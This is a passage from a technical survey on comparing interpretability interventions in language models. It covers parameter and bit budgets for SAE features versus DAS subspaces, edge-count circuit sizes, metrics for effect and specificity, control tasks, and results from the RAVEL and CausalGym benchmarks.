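The subspace has 164 times as many dimensions as the SAE feature, but the SAE has about 200 times as many trained and stored parameters as the subspace, so their ranking reverses. The head does well in every column except the first, where its budget is nearly as large as the subspace's.

The zero for the SAE feature is generous because it leaves out the search for that feature. Huang and colleagues searched with a linear classifier, which needs one weight for each combination of feature and possible answer. It needs about 98,000 weights for the six continents in their data and 2.6 million for the 158 countries, and the latter is almost four times as many numbers as the subspace stores. A binary mask over the same features would need 16,384 adjustable numbers. Neither set of numbers appears in the final edit, but both give the search more freedom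 to fit its examples.

However, counting all 134 million of the SAE's parameters overstates what the edit requires. If the experimenter adds the reconstruction error back, changing one feature requires only that feature's encoder weights, its decoder direction and a constant, which total 8,193 numbers.

The advantage in bits also shrinks as more features are selected. Specifying a set of 164 features out of 16,384 takes about 1,320 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of such sets. Specifying the 12,900 features in the largest mask that Hoang and colleagues learned takes roughly 47,000 bits, not far below the number needed to specify a probe direction.

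### Sharing the cost of an SAE

Charging the whole SAE to one concept seems unfair, since many can share it, while the cost of a subspace recurs with every new concept. If n concepts share an SAE, each bears 1/n of its parameters, and one can ask at what n the two methods cost the same. An SAE with m features has about 2md weights and a subspace stores kd numbers, so the width cancels and the break-even point is

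n = 2m/k

For m = 16,384 and k = 164, this gives a break-even point of 200 concepts. As k rises from 32 to 2,048 dimensions, the range that Huang and colleagues tried, the break-even point falls from 1,024 concepts to 16.

The paper's own experiment used far fewer than 200 attributes, with four to six for each type of entity. An SAE used only for the six city attributes has about 22 million parameters per attribute, 33 times as many as the 164-dimensional subspace. By this measure, a benchmark with few concepts puts SAEs at a disadvantage regardless of their quality.

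The budget also changes when a researcher downloads an SAE instead of training one. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues used SAEs from the public collections GemmaScope and LlamaScope and trained none themselves. Leaving out compute that someone else has already spent on training is reasonable when choosing a method to use tomorrow, but less so when asking whether a field should train SAEs or subspaces. Sharing an SAE across concepts also helps only if it has usable features for them, which a researcher can't know before looking. If 200 concepts share an SAE but only 50 have a usable feature, the training compute per success is four times what it would be if all 200 did.

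### Why percentages mislead

Papers often give the size of a selection as a percentage, but the same percentage can mean different numbers of directions or features for different methods. Huang and colleagues plot effect and specificity against the percentage of coordinates that each method changes in its own featurizer's output, from about 1 to about 50 percent. DAS, principal components and adversarial probes all rotate the residual stream, so each has 4,096 coordinates, and 1 percent is 41 directions. For the SAE, 1 percent is 164 features.

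The gap matters more for large selections. Swapping half of the residual stream's directions changes 2,048 of them and leaves the other 2,048 alone. Half of the SAE is 8,192 features, whose decoder directions can together span all 4,096 dimensions. The same percentage also covers more features in a larger dictionary. In an SAE with 65,000 features, 1 percent is 650 features, even though the model is the same.

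The raw number of features can also overstate how much a swap changes. Most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, and swapping a feature that is inactive on both prompts changes nothing. If an experimenter selects 164 features, of which five are active on the Paris prompt and five others on the Tokyo prompt, the swap moves the activation in at most ten dimensions. Swapping a 164-dimensional subspace normally changes all 164 coordinates. An informative report would therefore give the number of features selected, the number of dimensions their directions span, and the average number of features that change in a swap.

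### Labelled examples and computing time

Labels are harder to count than parameters because methods use different kinds. A probe needs each city's continent, and a researcher can generate all the prompt pairs that DAS needs from the same list. In one setting, Huang and colleagues put half of their 800 cities into the training set, and those 400 cities yield 159,600 ordered pairs. Counting pairs would make DAS appear to need about 400 times as many labels as a probe, although both rely on the same 400 facts. Multi-task DAS does need more labels, since it also uses the other five attributes of each city.

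The number of labelled training examples in MIB varies by task, from 110 multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects to 100,000 examples about cities. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS had the best average accuracy on the 110-question task, despite the apparent risk of overfitting. With that few questions, a subspace the size of the one in the worked example would have nearly 5,900 free parameters per question. Principal components take no labels to compute but did badly on this task, probably because so few examples give a poor estimate of them. The number of parameters is therefore a weak guide to how much data a method needs.

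Ranking the methods by computing time gives yet another order. On a single graphics card, Huang and colleagues' SAE took about 100 seconds for one pass over 100,000 stored activations. DAS with 128 dimensions took about 50 seconds for 1,000 swaps, which is 50 times as long per example. The SAE has far more parameters, but training it doesn't require running the language model or sending gradients back through it, as training DAS does.

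### How research on probes put a price on complexity

The idea of counting complexity as part of an interpretability method's budget comes from research on probes. A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the activations it reads. Hewitt and Liang showed this in 2019 with a control task that gives each word a random label and keeps that label the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on such a task only by memorising words. Researchers responded by using smaller probes or less training data, but they had no agreed rule for how small the probe or dataset should be.

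Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a number of bits. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations x, but only Alice has the labels y. She wants to send the labels in as short a message as possible, and a good probe helps because it makes most of them predictable. Bob doesn't have the probe, however, so she has to send that too. The length of the whole message is

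L = (bits for the probe's parameters θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(y | x)

where the sum runs over the examples. A label to which the probe gives a probability of one half costs 1 bit. Without any probe, each of the 45 part-of-speech tags in their data would cost log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. A large probe is worth sending only if it saves more bits on the labels than it costs.

Voita and Titov's first code saves bits by sending each of the probe's parameters only as precisely as necessary, so a weight whose exact value hardly matters adds almost nothing to the code's length. Their second, the online code, never sends the probe, and its length depends on how much labelled data the probe needs. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without help from a probe. She and Bob then train the same probe on those labels, use it to shorten the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far, and repeat until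 Bob has all the labels. If the probe learns the task from few examples, the later batches soon take few bits.

They tested both on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its lowest layer, which represents each word without context, a probe scored 93.7 percent on real parts of speech and 96.3 percent on the random tags of a control task. Judged by accuracy, the layer encodes random tags better than real ones, but message length gives the opposite ranking. The real tags took 163 kilobits and the random ones 267 with the first code, and 173 and 302 with the online code. Accuracy also gave the wrong ranking in eight of the ten probe designs they tried, and message length in none. The first code also shows how large a probe each task needs, because it prunes neurons that add more to the message length than they save. On the next layer up, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons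 kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov conclude from the agreement between the codes that needing few parameters and needing few examples both reflect the strength of the regularity in the data. If that also holds for interventions, parameter and label budgets are less separate than they look.

One could extend the method to DAS, whose loss is also a negative log-probability and so already measures bits, up to a constant factor. Compared with guessing among six continents, a perfect subspace saves at most 2.6 bits per swap, or about 260,000 bits on 100,000 examples. But at 16 bits per parameter, the subspace in the worked example takes 10.3 million bits to describe. It could save more bits than it takes to describe only if most of its parameters could be stored at very low precision, or if a much smaller subspace were enough.

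In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that the number of bits needed to send a parameter depends on a prior, a probability distribution over parameters that Alice and Bob agree on in advance. By choosing the prior, a researcher can make almost any favoured probe appear to need few bits. They also doubt that probes should be judged by a single number. They propose training many probes, plotting accuracy against complexity, and keeping the Pareto frontier, which consists of the probes that no other probe beats on both. They summarise the frontier by the area under it, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, but advise against reporting this score without the curve.

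They tried several measures of complexity. One was the rank of the probe's weight matrix, which is the number of dimensions the probe can read and so is similar to the dimension budget for edits. Another was the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measures its overall size. A third was how well a probe of the same design could memorise shuffled labels.

The results show that counting only simplicity can be misleading. In predicting parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, vectors that only identify the word beat BERT's activations at every level of complexity measured by the nuclear norm. This doesn't show that BERT's activations contain less grammatical information, because the task was so easy that a simple lookup table already got 86 percent right in English. On a harder task, working out which word in a sentence depends on which, BERT's hypervolume in English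 was 0.57, compared with 0.32 for the word-identity vectors. Pimentel and colleagues add that the choice of complexity measure affects how much linguistic structure a researcher finds.

Probes only read activations, so none of this work measured side effects, but its main lesson still applies to edits. A researcher who reports results for one 164-dimensional subspace and one SAE feature has one point on each of two different curves, and which method looks better can depend on where those points lie.

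### One scale for heads, neurons and edges

Another approach measures a selection by the share of the model's connections it includes. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues compare circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform a task. They needed a common measure because some methods select whole heads, others neurons, and others single connections.

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can alter what head A contributes to the input of head B while every other component still receives A's normal output. Such a connection from A to B is an edge. Mueller and colleagues derive the size of a circuit in two steps. Removing a head removes everything it sends, so a head counts as all of its outgoing edges. And if the circuit contains only some of the numbers in a component's output, each of its edges counts in proportion. The result is the weighted edge count,

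|C| = Σ (neurons of u in the circuit) / (all neurons of u)

where the sum runs over the edges from a component u to a component v in the circuit C. Dividing by the number of edges in the whole model gives a percentage. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, kept this measure for a competition in which every method had to supply circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent.

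Li and Janson count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, with three edges into each head from every earlier component, one each for its query, key and value. By the same rule, Llama2-7B has 1,592,881. A head in its first layer sends 31 × 32 × 3 = 2,976 edges to later heads, 32 to MLPs and one to the output, so including it uses 3,009 edges of the budget. A head in the last layer uses 2, because only one MLP and the output come after it. The smallest budget, 0.1 percent, is 1,592 edges. That covers about half of one first-layer head, or all 32 heads of the last layer with most of the budget left over. Mueller and colleagues ran their component-level methods on neurons because a single whole component could exceed the smaller budgets and leave the circuit empty.

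The weighted edge count includes all of a head's possible outgoing edges, which is 396 for a first-layer head. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested the 28,512 possible edges between heads in GPT-2 and found statistical support for 1,051 (3.7 percent), or about seven per head. Early heads did send to many later ones, so it is right to give them more weight than late heads, but most of the counted edges seem to carry little. Counting them all can still be defended, because ablating a head cuts all of its edges, used or not. The count then measures how much an experimenter disturbs the model, and is a much weaker measure of how much of the model's computation the circuit contains.

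The second step, counting the share of neurons, treats the numbers in a component's output as independent and equally important, but a head's output numbers are neither. All 4,096 depend on only 128 underlying numbers, so 128 well-chosen neurons will usually determine the rest. A circuit with those neurons is counted as using 3 percent of the head, although they contain all the information the head sends.

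The number of edges a component counts for also depends on how one draws the graph. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate copy at every token, which raises GPT-2's total to about 590,000 edges on a common test task. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) instead draws an edge wherever a head moves information from one token to another. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads then has 5,022,103 edges on a prompt of 100 tokens. Each head has one edge for each pair of tokens it can connect, or 5,050 edges in every layer but the last. A head in the first layer therefore counts for as many edges as one in the second-to-last, whereas under the rule used for Llama2-7B above they count for 3,009 and 99.

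Percentages of edges aren't comparable between models either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the share of edges in a circuit fell from 30.9 percent in Pythia-70m to 2.8 percent in Pythia-1.4b. Pythia-1b was an exception, at 9.1 percent compared with 4.4 percent in the smaller Pythia-410m, probably because it has fewer layers and heads and so a much smaller graph. The total number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges is a smaller percentage of a larger graph.

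Learned subspaces of the residual stream cannot be measured on this scale, because the stream is not a component with outgoing edges. One could extend the count to include every edge that crosses the point of the edit, since an edit to the stream alters all the messages passing through it. Halfway through Llama2-7B, 529 earlier components send to 1,553 later inputs, which makes 821,537 edges. A subspace with 4 percent of the dimensions would then count as about 32,900 edges, eleven times as many as a first-layer head, although it edits only slightly more dimensions than the head does. MIB does not make this conversion, and its track for subspaces and SAE features does not penalize size.

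## How are effect and specificity measured and set against the budget?

Researchers score the effect of an edit either by counting how often the model's answer changes as predicted or by measuring how far its probabilities shift. An edit can do well on one score and badly on the other, so the choice of score can change how methods rank even before researchers account for the budget.

### Counting new answers or measuring the shift

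Interchange intervention accuracy is the count. Huang and colleagues call it Cause:

Cause = (swaps after which the model gives the counterfactual answer) / (all swaps)

The other approach uses logits. Let y_b be the answer to the base prompt ("Europe"), y_s the answer that the source should produce ("Asia"), and d the logit of y_s minus the logit of y_b. The change in logit difference is d after the edit minus d before it. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 tasks on English grammar, use a log odds ratio instead:

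log [ p(y_b)/p(y_s) × p\*(y_s)/p\*(y_b) ]

where p is a probability before the edit and p\* one after it. With natural logarithms the two measures are identical, because the sum in softmax cancels in p(y_s)/p(y_b) and leaves just the exponential of d.

Three invented edits show how the count and the shift can disagree.

| Edit | Probability of "Europe" | Probability of "Asia" | Log odds ratio | Model answers "Asia"? |
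|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, same answer | 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.02 → 0.30 | 3.4 | No |
| Tiny shift, new answer | 0.41 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Model breaks down | 0.80 → 0.001 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 6.0 | No |

The last edit gets the highest log odds ratio even though the model puts almost all its probability on an unrelated word. The log odds ratio also has no upper limit, so a few extreme prompts can dominate an average. The count avoids both problems, but it scores the first edit as a complete failure.

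For circuits, Mueller and colleagues turn the logit difference m into a proportion they call faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means it matches the full model. They say they chose the logit difference because Zhang and Nanda (2024) recommend it. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) cites the same paper for preferring a different measure to the logit difference, so the advice on metrics isn't settled.

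### Checking that other answers stay put

Specificity needs prompts on which nothing should happen. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues make the same swap on questions about the other attributes and count how often the original answer survives:

Iso = average over the other attributes of (swaps after which the original answer remains) / (all swaps)

Iso can be too high. If the base is Vienna and the source is Berlin, the language is German for both, so the answer stays "German" even if the edit carried the language across. Iso also counts only changes of answer, so an edit that cuts the probability of "French" from 0.95 to 0.50 does not lower Iso as long as "French" is still the top answer.

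Comparing whole probability distributions removes this last blind spot. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(t) log [ p(t)/p\*(t) ]

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero only if the edit leaves every probability as it was. Experimenters can average it over any text, without labels, which makes it convenient for checking unrelated prompts. But an average hides how the damage is distributed. An edit that wrecks one prompt in a hundred, at 3 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), averages 0.03 nats, the same as an edit that nudges every prompt by a harmless 0.03.

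A more serious problem is that tests on unrelated prompts can miss side effects on related properties. An edit meant to change only the continent may also change the language, yet have no effect on a question about algebra. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) therefore separates general specificity (fluency and benchmark performance) from control specificity, which covers properties closely related to the target, and robust specificity, which covers whether those related properties are preserved under shifts such as adversarial attacks. Most of the earlier work it reviews tested only general specificity or none of the three.

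Another weakness of benchmark scores as a measure of side effects is that they can rise as well as fall. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score for each ability and steering strength, so a positive number means damage. Averaging these differences could hide side effects, because a gain in mathematics could cancel a loss in general knowledge.

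### What an edit that does nothing scores

RAVEL's overall score is the unweighted average of Cause and Iso, so an intervention that leaves the activation unchanged can score 50 percent. Suppose the test uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, and the two entities always differ on the target attribute. Every control answer then stays correct, so Iso is 100 percent, and the model never gives the source's answer, so Cause is 0.

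If the cities differed on every attribute, a swap that carried over everything about Tokyo would also average 50 percent, with a Cause of 100 percent and an Iso of 0. Swapping everything on a random share q of the prompts and nothing on the rest would give a Cause of q and an Iso of 1 − q, which average 50 percent whatever q is. A score of 50 percent therefore reflects no ability to separate one attribute from another.

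In the actual benchmark the baseline is a little lower, because Llama2-7B answers between 94.3 and 97.1 percent of the selected prompts correctly, depending on entity type. Making no intervention should therefore score about 47 to 49, or slightly more if some pairs share the target value. On entities outside the training data, Huang and colleagues' principal components scored 39.5 and their SAE scored 48.6.

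An edit with almost no effect can still have an average close to 50. For the language of new cities, the SAE features had an Iso of 91.8 percent and a Cause of 5.0 percent, which average to 48.4. The harmonic mean, 2 × Cause × Iso / (Cause + Iso), is 9.5 and would be zero for an edit that did nothing. But it is 50 for the random mixture with q at one half, which separates attributes no better than doing nothing. Cause + Iso − 100 is zero for both the random mixture and an edit that does nothing, and −3.2 for the SAE's language features.

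### Why a ratio rewards weak edits

Dividing the change on target prompts by the change on off-target prompts can rank an edit that does almost nothing above one with a large effect. In an invented example, one edit shifts the target log odds by 4.0 and the off-target log odds by 0.1, for a ratio of 40, while another shifts them by 0.02 and 0.0001, for a ratio of 200. For a fixed target change, the ratio grows without limit as the off-target change approaches zero, and with no edit at all it is 0/0.

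The ratio of effect to side effects is even less reliable when the two are measured in different units. For a small edit of size s, the target logit difference changes roughly in proportion to s, but the KL divergence on other prompts grows with s². If the two are 2s and 0.5s², the ratio is 4/s, so weakening the edit from s = 1 to s = 0.1 raises the ratio from 4 to 40. An experimenter can therefore make the ratio as high as they like by weakening the edit.

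Small denominators also magnify noise. If the off-target change is 0.010 ± 0.009, the ratio could vary nineteenfold. Adding a constant to the denominator prevents very large ratios, but the ranking may then depend on the constant. Faithfulness is also a ratio, and it becomes unstable when the full model barely outperforms the fully ablated one.

Reporting effect and specificity separately preserves information that a ratio loses. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) steered SAE features in a model that writes reports on medical images, and sorted the results into four cases: only the intended change, only unintended changes, both, or neither. Unintended changes outnumbered intended ones. Some of them were counted because the original report contained little more than a statement that nothing significant had changed, so the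 extra detail in the steered report was scored as unintended.

### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

"Selectivity" has two meanings in this literature. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used it for a probe's accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on the control task with a random label for each word:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

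On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. It was only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe but had a much greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

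This kind of selectivity measures how much of a result the method could have produced from meaningless labels. It doesn't measure side effects, since a probe doesn't edit anything. The same check is also useful for edits, and Arora and colleagues adapted it. In one of their tasks, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". In the control version, the two answers become "dog" and "give". Neither word is a natural continuation, so if a method still finds a direction that switches between them, that shows how freely the method can search.

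Arora and colleagues gave every method the same dimension budget by letting it change only one direction. On Pythia-6.9b, the largest model they tested, DAS had an average log odds ratio of 9.95, compared with 3.42 for a linear probe. After they subtracted the control score, DAS fell to 2.48 and the probe led with 3.79. The probe's score rose because its control score was sometimes negative. DAS trains on the model's outputs and can fit arbitrary ones, which Arora and colleagues think explains much of its advantage. The subtraction doesn't show that DAS causes more side effects, because testing for those would require separate questions whose answers should stay the same.

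The choice of control also matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task is unlike real language because its labels never depend on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always gets the same control label, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity may mean only that the activations make words easy to identify.

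*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) designs its controls around a specific shortcut. It uses a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model will succeed at a task, but the probe could do this by decoding each activation's position in the text. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which keeps that position's success rate. The two controls give two selectivity scores for the same probe, one for what it decodes beyond position and one for whether it separates successes from failures at the same position.

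### Completeness and selectivity in causal probing

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use "selectivity" in the sense of few side effects. They edit an activation and then read it with validation probes, which they trained on separate data from the probes that guide the edit. One validation probe predicts the target property and another a property that should not change. With δ for the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions), the scores are

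completeness C = 1 − δ(target distribution after the edit, intended distribution)

selectivity S = 1 − δ(other distribution after, other distribution before) / m

reliability R = 2CS/(C + S)

where m is the largest distance possible from the starting distribution. The formula for completeness is for edits that install a new value. For edits that remove a property, the intended distribution is uniform and Canby and colleagues rescale the distance so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

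They tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target is the number of the subject ("boy"), which should determine the verb, and the other property is the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). For each method they chose the strength with the highest reliability. The results for the last layer were:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
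|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Pushes the activation across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows a nonlinear probe's gradient towards the new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative null-space projection | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes directions found by an adversarial linear probe | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Two other gradient methods performed similarly to FGSM. Installing a new value worked better than removing the old one, even though AlterRep (which installs) and null-space projection (which removes) use the same classifiers. The ranking varied by layer, with the gradient methods most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

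Because reliability is a harmonic mean, an edit that does nothing scores close to zero despite its perfect selectivity. But the selectivity scale is flawed, because an edit that completely erased the number of "keys" would still score about 0.5. Such an edit would move the probe from near certainty to 50–50, which is half the largest possible distance. FGSM's score of 0.40 is worse than that of total erasure, so it often pushed the probe towards the wrong number.

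These scores also describe what a probe can read, which may differ from what the model uses. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal may score poorly because the validation probes were trained only on unedited activations, and every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number. They also compared the scores with BERT's behaviour in the last layer and found that more reliable edits generally disrupted its choice of verb more. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same three scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M.

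### A selectivity score that random edits pass

A metric can fail even when its formula looks sensible, and the easiest way to check for this is to score a random edit. Young ran this check for an SAE trained on recurrent language models, which store their memory in a matrix. Each token adds a rank-one matrix (the product of a column and a row) to that memory, and the SAE's features are rank-one matrices that can replace one of these additions.

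Young measured selectivity by top-K overlap, which compares lists of the K highest-ranked entries. Random rank-one edits of the same size as the real ones averaged 0.9953 across 47 combinations of layer and head, and 39 of the 47 scored above 0.99. Edits chosen to be perpendicular to the SAE feature scored 0.998. The score stayed the same to four decimal places when Young made the edits thirty times larger. A selectivity above 0.99 is therefore not evidence, on its own, that a feature's effect is specific.

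KL divergence from the unedited model's output did distinguish them. In layer 9, replacing the model's own addition with the matching SAE feature gave a median divergence of 0.40, compared with 1.09 for deleting the addition and 2.02 for inserting a random feature with the same coefficient. Across three layers, the matching feature gave a lower divergence than deletion at 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions. Joshi and colleagues warn that without a precise target, even well-designed metrics may validate structure that is no better than a random baseline.

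### Bringing in the budget

The simplest correction is to divide the effect by the number of dimensions. This assumes that twice the dimensions should give twice the effect, which can't hold for a score capped at 100 percent. A ten-dimensional subspace that works on every prompt gets 10 points per dimension, which is lower than the 15 points for a single direction that works on 15 percent of prompts. Dividing specificity by size makes even less sense, because specificity is perfect at size zero and usually falls as an edit grows.

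Arora and colleagues avoid the division by fixing the size at one direction for all methods. This is reasonable for their tasks, which all involve a distinction between two options, but a concept such as a city's country may not fit into one direction. If it doesn't, the comparison favours methods whose first direction is best.

Plotting both scores over a range of sizes shows where the ranking of methods changes. Huang and colleagues plot three sizes per method and find that larger selections generally have a higher Cause and a lower Iso. With these curves, the comparison doesn't depend on one chosen size, but there is no single best method when two curves cross.

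Mueller and colleagues summarise the curve by its area. With k as the share of the model's edges in the circuit, they define

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A high CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) means that the method finds circuits that perform the task well. A low CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) means that the circuits behave like the full model. The two differ when leaving out harmful components makes a circuit outperform the model. A faithfulness of 1.2 raises CPR but also adds 0.2 to the distance.

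The area depends heavily on how the circuit sizes are spaced along the axis. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges, and join the points with straight lines. The three largest sizes (20, 50 and 100 percent) carry 85 percent of the weight, while the four sizes up to 1 percent carry 1.4 percent. At 100 percent the circuit is the whole model, so a quarter of the weight goes to a point where every method scores 1. Excelling at finding very small circuits therefore adds almost nothing to a method's area. On a logarithmic axis, every tenfold increase in size would count equally.

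The Pareto frontier needs no weights. It keeps every setting that no other setting matches or beats on effect, specificity and size at once. Its drawback is that it may keep nearly every setting, and it always includes doing nothing, which has perfect specificity at size zero.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. Method A selects SAE features and method B learns a subspace. Effect is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer, and specificity is the percentage of control answers that stay the same.

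| Dimensions | A: effect | A: specificity | B: effect | B: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 98 | 4 | 99 |
| 5 | 34 | 97 | 20 | 97 |
| 10 | 40 | 96 | 40 | 95 |
| 20 | 44 | 95 | 62 | 92 |
| 50 | 47 | 93 | 80 | 84 |
| 100 | 48 | 91 | 86 | 70 |

If each method is scored at the size where it does best per dimension, A scores 20 points per dimension and B scores at most 4. Yet B has the larger effect at every size above ten, and the higher average of effect and specificity. The rankings disagree only because the per-dimension scores are taken at different sizes. At any one size, dividing both effects by the same number can't change which is larger.

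The area under the effect curve depends on where the curve stops. Up to 10 dimensions, A's average height is 33 and B's is 22. Up to 20, A leads by only 0.3 points, and up to 100, B leads by 71 to 45. On a logarithmic axis, B's lead up to 100 shrinks to 43 to 38. The frontier rules out only three of the twelve settings, leaving five from A and four from B.

The choice between A and B depends on how much specificity the user needs, which has to be decided separately from the table. If the user needs at least 95 percent, A with 20 features is the better choice, with an effect of 44 compared with at most 40 for B. If 90 percent is enough, B with 20 dimensions is better, with an effect of 62 compared with at most 48 for A.

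### What to report

A comparison should report effect and specificity separately at every size tested, and state which prompts and which kind of edit produced them. Readers can then compute any average, ratio or area, which they couldn't do from a summary alone. Reporting the number of changed answers alongside the log odds ratio also helps, as does including closely related questions among the controls. For steering, a separate curve should show how the results vary with strength, since increasing the strength can by itself increase a method's effect.

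The same table should include a row for no intervention. This requires one run of the unedited model and gives the baseline for any combined score, which is close to 50 on RAVEL.

The comparison should also include a matched random control at each size. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional activation contains, on average, a share k/d of the squared difference between two activations. In Llama2-7B, that share is 1 percent for 41 dimensions and 50 percent for 2,048, so the control matters most for large subspaces. For SAEs, the random features should be active about as often as the selected ones, or the control is too easy to beat.

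A random subspace controls for size but not for training, because it isn't fitted to any data. Methods that learn from the model's outputs therefore also need a control task like that of Arora and colleagues, which runs the same search on the same number of examples but with arbitrary answers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does the equivalent for probes by training controls on ten different shufflings of the labels, with the same capacity and budget as the real probes. Repeating the control also shows how much the score varies by chance.

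## Which method best isolates a concept at one place in a model?

When researchers use several methods to choose what to swap at the same place in the same model, subspaces learned by DAS or one of its variants usually score highest, and SAE features usually score no higher than plain neurons. However, most of these comparisons didn't hold the size of the edit equal, and DAS is trained on the same kind of swap used to test it.

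### Grammar tasks with one direction per method

CausalGym (Arora et al., 2024) has the strictest budget. It compares seven methods for choosing a direction in the residual stream of Pythia models. Each method supplies only one direction, and the edit is an interchange along it. CausalGym gave every method the same 400 examples per task and tested it on the same 100 new ones. At each layer, it took the largest log odds ratio that the edit produced at any part of the sentence, and then averaged these maxima over the layers.

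The table gives the results for a small and a large model. The "after control" columns show each method's score minus its score on the version of the task with the arbitrary answers "dog" and "give".

| Method | Pythia-31m: effect | Pythia-31m: after control | Pythia-6.9b: effect | Pythia-6.9b: after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 5.82 | 2.75 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.22 | 2.63 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
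| Difference in means | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Two-cluster k-means | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had the largest effect in all nine models. After the subtraction, it clearly led only in the two smallest. It was level with the probe in Pythia-70m, and the probe led in the six larger models. Difference in means also beat DAS in the three largest. DAS found an effect even in an untrained Pythia-1b, which had not learned any grammar.

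Labels alone don't guarantee a useful direction. Linear discriminant analysis uses the same labels as difference in means, but it also multiplies that difference by the inverse of the activations' covariance, and its direction did only slightly better than a random one. A likely reason is that the multiplication favours directions along which activations vary little, so a swap moves the activation only a short distance.

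CausalGym contains no questions whose answers should stay the same, so it ranks the methods by effect and can't show whether any of them isolates a concept.

### Facts about cities, verbs and laureates

RAVEL, also from 2024, tests specificity as well. Huang and colleagues scored each method's edits to Llama2-7B by the average of Cause and Iso. One version of the test uses new entities with familiar prompts, and the other uses new prompts with familiar entities. The last two columns show Cause and Iso separately for new cities.

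| Method | Training signal | New entities | New prompts | New cities: Cause | New cities: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | None | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Principal components | None; labels for selection | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE features | None; labels for selection | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Mask on neurons | Counterfactual answers | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
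| DAS | Counterfactual answers | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task mask on neurons | The same, plus answers that should not change | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, plus answers that should not change | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

An edit that does nothing scores about 48. Principal components scored below that, and on new entities the SAE features and the adversarial probe scored barely above it. The SAE features mostly failed by changing too little. Principal components failed by changing too much, since for most attributes they scored highest at the largest size tried, where the edit nearly swaps the whole vector.

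DAS leads on effect, and multi-task DAS leads on specificity. For new cities, the multi-task version scores 16 points lower on effect and 38 points higher on specificity. Someone who needs the largest possible effect would choose plain DAS despite its lower average score.

Huang and colleagues gave each method the edit size that did best on development data, so the size can differ between these scores. In their plots of edits to between about 1 and 50 percent of the vector's coordinates, multi-task DAS already scored high when it edited only about 4 percent.

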